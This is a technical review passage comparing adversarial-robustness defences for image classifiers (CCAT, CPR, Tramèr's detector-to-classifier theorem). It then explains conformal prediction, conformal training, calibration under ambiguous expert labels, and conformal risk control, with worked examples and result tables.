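For a fair comparison, they gave the adversarially trained networks a confidence threshold too. Their thresholds reject about 1% of correctly classified untouched digits, and 5% of correctly classified untouched images on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images on which each method fails. In the columns without a qualification, a method fails if it rejects or misclassifies the untouched image, or if it accepts and misclassifies a perturbed one. Training used the lower budget for each dataset. CPR is Chen and colleagues' own method, here applied to an adversarially trained network.

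| Dataset and L∞ budget | Adversarial training with rejection | CCAT | CCAT, if rejecting tiny changes also counts | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.4% | 16.8% | 92.6% | 3.9% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100% | 24.5% | 99.4% | 9.6% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 100% | 44.2% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 88.2% | 94.5% | 100% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 72.3% | 100% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 89.5% | 91.2% | 100% | 82.9% |

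The MNIST results support Stutz's argument about unfamiliar attacks. Adversarial training fails completely when the attack budget grows from 0.3 to 0.4, while CCAT still handles about three quarters of the images. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, CCAT does slightly worse than adversarial training when the attack budget is twice the training budget. When the two budgets are equal, CCAT does worse on all three datasets, though only barely on SVHN.

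Chen and colleagues attribute CCAT's weaker results to their stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, their figure of 72.3% is close to the 68.4% in the original paper. The two studies use different budgets and thresholds, and Chen and colleagues count rejected untouched images as failures, so the stronger attacks may explain little of this gap. Their main experiments also use only L∞ attacks, so they leave the claim that CCAT carries over to other norms largely untested.

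### The cost of rejecting

Thresholded robust test error does not count a rejected perturbed input as an error. Chen and colleagues object that such rejections often cause problems. If a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, the car may need a human to adjust its speed. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working can try to cause rejections instead of mistakes.

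They therefore also count it as a failure if a network rejects an image changed by up to 5% of the budget, which is 0.02 for the MNIST budget of 0.4. Changes this small can make CCAT reject 99.30% of the test digits, although it rejects only 1.82% of them unchanged.

The training target explains much of this. With a training budget of 0.3 and ρ = 10, a change of 0.02 gives λ ≈ 0.50, so the target confidence in the true label is only about 55%. A network that follows its target closely will therefore reject many images that any person could read. A smaller ρ would keep confidence higher for small changes, but it would also make confident errors more likely for larger ones.

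On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the 5% rule is less realistic. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in steps of 1/255, and 5% of either budget is less than one step, so saving the image would erase the change. Chen and colleagues also tried 10%, which is 1.6/255 at the larger budget, enough for a change of one step. CCAT again failed on 100% of the images.

Their alternative, CPR, ignores confidence. It runs a short attack on each incoming image, within a small radius, and rejects the image if the predicted class changes. In effect, it rejects images close to the boundary between two classes. Suppose every untouched image is correctly classified and at least three quarters of the budget away from that boundary, and the classifier rejects everything within a quarter of the budget of it. After a change of up to half the budget, the classifier still accepts the image and labels it correctly.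 A full-budget change can push an image at most a quarter of the budget past the boundary, so the classifier rejects any image that crosses it.

Real images are less well separated, but CPR's failure rates hardly rise when rejecting images with tiny changes counts as a failure. CPR is slower because each prediction needs 10 to 20 additional attack steps. It also rejects many images with large changes, and if every rejection within the full budget of 0.3 counts as an error, it succeeds on at most 12.3% of digits. Whether CPR is a good defence therefore depends on how much of a problem rejections are in a given application.

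### How much rejection can help

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if a defence can detect manipulations up to a certain size, then a classifier with unlimited computing time can recognize what the image originally showed for manipulations up to at least half that size.

The proof turns a detector, meaning a classifier that may reject, into a classifier that always gives a label. Suppose the detector labels an image x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within a budget ε of x. An attacker then changes x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the changed image, its label is correct, and the new classifier uses it. If the detector rejects the changed image, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for any image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. Such an image always exists,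 because x itself is within range. Every image in the search is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector cannot accept it with a wrong label. The new classifier is therefore robust up to ε/2.

For a neural network, this search is far too slow to carry out reliably. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr points to evidence that robustness is limited more by data than by computing power. A detector that implies a far better classifier than anyone has built is therefore suspicious. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied implausibly robust classifiers. One was reported to have 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L2 changes of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, where the most robust known classifier had 30%. Most of the papers on these detectors included no tests against adaptive attacks,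 and stronger attacks later broke a number of the detectors.

CCAT was not among the 14, but Chen and colleagues' measurements allow the same check. CCAT's accuracy of 75.5% on digits at a budget of 0.4 implies a slow classifier with at least that accuracy at 0.2. Tramèr lists an ordinary classifier with 94% at 0.25, so the CCAT result is plausible, and it leaves considerable room for improvement.

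The theorem also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2, and this detector is robust up to ε. CPR, a fast approximation of this idea, reaches 90.4% on digits at a budget of 0.4, which is much closer than CCAT gets to what Tramèr's construction would allow. The exact construction doubles the budget, but it also rejects untouched images that lie too close to a boundary.

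Rejection does not remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy in the task that Tsipras and colleagues invented, either. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector that correctly labels 99% of untouched examples faces the same 19% limit as a classifier with that accuracy, only against changes of 4μ instead of 2μ. (Tramèr's text states this consequence for half the original budget, but the proof supports it only for twice the budget.)

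## Predicting sets of classes with a guarantee

Robust training and a reject option can both reduce mistakes, but neither gives a hospital a bound on how often the deployed system will miss the right answer. High test accuracy doesn't either, as Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*. They use conformal prediction, the method behind Stutz's proposal to predict sets of classes. The user chooses the coverage, the probability that a set contains the true class.

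Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) stresses that the method adds a measure of uncertainty to a model that already works well, rather than solving the prediction problem from scratch.

### From probabilities to a set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. Suppose there are 99 calibration images and the user wants 90% coverage.

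1. For each calibration image, compute a score: one minus the probability that the network gives to the true class. A high score means that the network nearly missed the right answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.75.
3. For a new image, include every class whose score is at most 0.75, which means every class with a probability of at least 25%.

If the network gives a new image 55% for cat, 30% for dog, 12% for truck and 3% for ship, the scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.88 and 0.97, and the set is {cat, dog}. An image with 97% for cat gets the set {cat}. In general, with n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, which is 100 × 0.9 = 90 in this example.

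The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the 99 calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. If there are no ties, the score of the new image's true class is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. The set contains the true class exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, so the coverage is 90%.

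This argument holds for any network, but a poor network produces larger sets. A program that always lists every class has perfect coverage but is useless. Researchers therefore compare methods by inefficiency, the average number of classes in a set.

### What the average hides

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all the images the system might be given. Coverage for a particular class or kind of patient, called conditional coverage, can be lower. Suppose the sets include the true condition for 98% of 900 patients with common conditions, but for only 18% of 100 patients with rare ones. Overall coverage is (882 + 18)/1,000 = 90%, but a doctor who relies on that figure for a patient with a rare condition will usually be misled.

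*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) reports that this also happens on real data, where the standard method reaches its average coverage by covering some classes far too rarely and others more often than necessary. A separate threshold for each class would fix this, but that requires enough examples of every class. With only eight examples and a 90% target, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the class has to go into every set. The 2023 paper instead pools the calibration data of classes with similar scores. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* aims for guarantees that hold at least approximately for any input. ML Anthology, a publication index, also lists Stutz as a co-author of *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes* (2026).

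Coverage also depends on which examples happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 independent examples, the true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, which falls to about 1 point with 999. Amann (2025), in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, objects that users want a guarantee for the data they have, not an average over possible datasets. The paper studies full conformal prediction, which uses the same data for training and calibration, and proves that coverage for the user's own data approaches the target as the dataset grows, provided that the scores barely change when one example is left out. The size of the prediction sets varies as well, and *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) warns that a small calibration set can make their size very unstable even when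 the network is good.

### Training for smaller sets

Ordinary training raises the probability of the true class without regard to the sets that conformal prediction will later build. Stutz and his co-authors' conformal training simulates the whole procedure on each mini-batch of training examples:

1. The program splits the mini-batch randomly into two halves.
2. It computes a threshold τ from the first half. A smooth approximation of sorting lets it calculate how a small change in the weights would move the threshold.
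3. For each image x in the second half, it gives every class k a soft membership between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.
4. It penalises large sets and adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty.

The soft membership and the size loss are

$$C_k(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(E_k(x)-\tau)/T\big)}, \qquad \Omega(x) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k C_k(x) - \kappa\Big).$$

In the simplest version, E_k is the probability of class k, so high values now favour inclusion. The temperature T controls how soft the decision is, and κ is usually 1, so that a set with a single class is not penalised. For the cat image above, with τ = 0.25 and T = 0.1, the memberships are 0.95 for cat, 0.62 for dog, 0.21 for truck and 0.10 for ship. They add up to 1.89, so the loss is 0.89. Training can lower the loss by making dog less probable, or by raising the true-class probabilities in the first half of the batch, which raises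 the threshold.

An optional classification loss rewards sets that include the true class. Training needs large enough batches. With a permitted error rate of 1%, training on handwritten digits failed to converge with batches of 100, probably because the 50 images used to estimate the threshold were too few.

After training, the user discards these thresholds and computes a new one from fresh calibration data by the ordinary method. The guarantee holds for any network fixed before calibration, so the approximations during training cannot weaken it.

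The table gives the average set size at 99% coverage, with the classification loss included. The threshold method is the one described above. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) adds up the class probabilities, starting from the most probable class, until the total reaches a calibrated threshold.

| Dataset | Threshold, ordinary training | Threshold, conformal training | APS, ordinary training | APS, conformal training |
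|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.23 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.05 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| EMNIST (52 classes) | 2.66 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.63 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.73 |

Conformal training reduces set sizes most for APS, but on EMNIST and CIFAR-100, switching from APS to the threshold method without retraining gives smaller sets than conformal training achieves with APS. For the threshold method, the gain is substantial only on clothing. Without the classification loss, conformal training has no effect on EMNIST and slightly enlarges the sets on CIFAR-100, to 10.78. It can also make the network's single best guess less accurate, by 2–6% when training starts from scratch.

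Conformal training can also influence which classes appear together in a set. For example, a doctor may not want a list of harmless conditions to include a frightening one without good reason. As a stand-in for such cases, Stutz and his co-authors divided CIFAR-100 into 35 human-made and 65 natural classes and penalised natural classes in the sets for human-made objects. The share of those sets with at least one natural class fell from 40.09% to 15.77%.

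Because the guarantee still held, the average set grew from about 10.4 classes to 16.5, and 70.26% of the sets for natural images now contained a human-made class. When the penalty instead applied to human-made classes in the sets for natural images, only 17.56% of those sets contained one, and the average set grew much less, to 11.35 classes.

### Whether the size loss is ad hoc

Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024) got much worse results with conformal training in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*. They trained every network from scratch, whereas Stutz and his co-authors had used conformal training on CIFAR only for a final layer on top of an already trained network. On CIFAR-100, at 99% coverage with the threshold method, ordinary training gave sets of 19.70 classes on average. Conformal training gave 32.80 with the size loss alone and 66.48 with the classification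 loss added. Correia and colleagues also found the method sensitive to its settings.

They call their own training objectives "more principled", which suggests that the size loss is ad hoc. But they also derive a justification for it. Let H(Y|X) be the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the image is known. For a permitted error rate α below 50%,

$$H(Y\mid X) \;\le\; \lambda + \Big(1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}\Big)\,\log \mathbb{E}\,|C(X)| ,$$

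where |C(X)| is the size of the set and λ does not depend on the network. The network cannot change the entropy itself, so training for smaller sets brings this upper bound closer to it. The standard cross-entropy loss is also an upper bound on the same quantity.

However, a theoretical basis does not ensure good training. One of Correia and colleagues' objectives is a tighter bound than the size loss but uses only set size, and it did even worse on CIFAR-100, averaging 40.30 classes per set. Another also uses the network's probabilities and had the best result, averaging 14.61. They attribute the difference to set size alone being too weak a signal to train a large network from scratch. This objection is more serious than the charge of being ad hoc, and it favours using conformal training to adjust networks that are already good. Doing so also partly answers *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive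 Conformal Classification)* (2026), which objects to the resources retraining requires.

### When experts disagree

The coverage guarantee applies to the labels in the calibration set, which may be doubtful. Confirming a skin condition can require invasive tests, so datasets often record the diagnosis most doctors gave. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) shows that calibrating on these majority diagnoses makes the prediction sets too small.

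Suppose one dermatologist ranks eczema first and psoriasis second, while another names only psoriasis. The aggregation method gives a condition 1 point for each first place and half a point for each second place. Eczema gets 1 point and psoriasis 1.5, so their plausibilities are 40% and 60%. A vote would record psoriasis as the truth, so the set {psoriasis} would count as a complete success even though it leaves out eczema, which has a plausibility of 40%.

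Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws several labels for each calibration image according to the plausibilities. With ten draws, this patient appears about six times with psoriasis and four times with eczema. If the network gives psoriasis 70% and eczema 20%, the psoriasis copies have a score of 0.3 and the eczema copies 0.8. High scores like 0.8 raise the threshold, so future sets include more of the conditions that a minority of experts would name.

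Repeated copies of a patient are not exchangeable with a new patient, who appears only once, and this weakens the guarantee:

| Procedure | Guaranteed coverage | For a 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled label per image | 1 − α | 90% |
| Several sampled labels per image | 1 − 2α | 80% |
| Several labels and a second calibration split | (1 − α)(1 − δ) | 89.1% if δ = 1% |

The factor of two comes from averaging p-values. For each draw of labels, a candidate class has a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration examples that fit their labels no better than the new image fits that class. The true class has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. Averaging the p-values from several draws can double this probability because they all come from the same images. The third procedure uses additional calibration data to estimate how the averages are distributed, and δ is the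 permitted chance that this estimate is too far off.

In the experiments, coverage with several labels stayed close to 1 − α and varied less than with a single label. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes replacing p-values with e-values, which measure evidence and remain valid when averaged, even if they depend on each other.

The main test used 1,949 dermatology cases with up to six photographs each and 419 possible conditions. Stutz and colleagues set a target of 73% coverage (72% in the paper's abstract) to match the classifier, whose three most probable conditions included the voted label in 72.6% of cases. When they calibrated on votes, the sets covered only about 62% of the experts' plausibility. When they calibrated on ten sampled labels per case, coverage averaged 73% over 100 random splits of the data, and the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.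 In one case, the vote-based set had missed conditions that the experts had named, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

The repair works, but the guarantee in this experiment is modest. For a 73% target, the guaranteed coverage of 1 − 2α is only 46%, and even the 73% observed leaves out more than a quarter of the plausibility. The guarantee also concerns what experts would say, not the disease itself, so a mistake that all the dermatologists share will carry over into the sets.

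### Shifted and attacked inputs

Exchangeability fails if the hospital buys a new camera or the mix of patients changes. In a small demonstration with ImageNet photographs in the 2023 paper, a network was 71.3% accurate on the original images and 60.2% accurate on randomly distorted versions. Calibration on original images gave about 90% coverage on other originals but only slightly above 80% on the distorted ones.

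Adding distorted copies to the calibration set raised coverage on distorted images considerably, but made the prediction sets larger for both distorted and undistorted images. This helps only with distortions the user anticipated. For other shifts, Stutz and colleagues suggest adapting existing methods that give more weight to calibration examples resembling the new data, but they did not test this.

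An attack is worse than a random distortion because the attacker looks for the change that pushes the true class out of the set. If an attack can lower the probability of "cat" from 55% to 1%, the threshold of 25% excludes it, and the original 90% guarantee does not cover such images. A guarantee that holds under attack needs a limit on how far any change within the perturbation budget can move the scores. Conformal prediction therefore does not replace robust training.

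### From coverage to other risks

For some uses, a missing class is the wrong error to count. A program that marks polyps in images of the colon should limit the share of polyp pixels it misses. Conformal risk control does this by choosing a decision threshold t such that

$$\frac{1}{N+1}\Big(B + \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(t)\Big) \le \alpha ,$$

where L_i is the loss on calibration image i, here the share of polyp pixels missed, and B is the largest possible loss. With 99 images, B = 1 and a limit of 5%, the 99 losses may add up to at most 4. The method requires exchangeable data and a loss that only rises as the threshold rises.

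In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) build this step into training, much as Stutz and his co-authors did for coverage. Yeh and colleagues split each mini-batch, choose the threshold on one half and improve performance on the other. They credit the name "conformal risk training" to Stutz's blog but say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to develop a method for it.

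On polyp images from four public datasets, all the compared methods kept the share of polyp pixels they missed at the chosen limit of 1%, 5% or 10%. But at the 1% limit, models given risk control only after ordinary training wrongly marked as many as 80% of healthy pixels as polyps. Conformal risk training reduced these false alarms by 23–42% on average, depending on the limit.

Yeh and colleagues also extended the guarantee to the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%, and tested it on a battery that buys and sells electricity. Their method improved the battery's overall objective, which is mainly profit, by 7.2–22.6% over risk control applied after training. The guarantee is less secure here because it depends on a maximum possible loss, which they took from the training and validation data. A price spike outside the range in those data could invalidate the guarantee.

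They name factual errors in language models' answers as another risk that such methods could limit, and the alignment of language models as a promising application, but their experiments include neither. To limit factual errors, the threshold might determine how many doubtful claims to delete from an answer. The loss would be the number of false claims that remain, divided by the number of claims originally made. The calibration questions would have to be exchangeable with the questions that users later ask, which is hard to ensure for a system open to the public.
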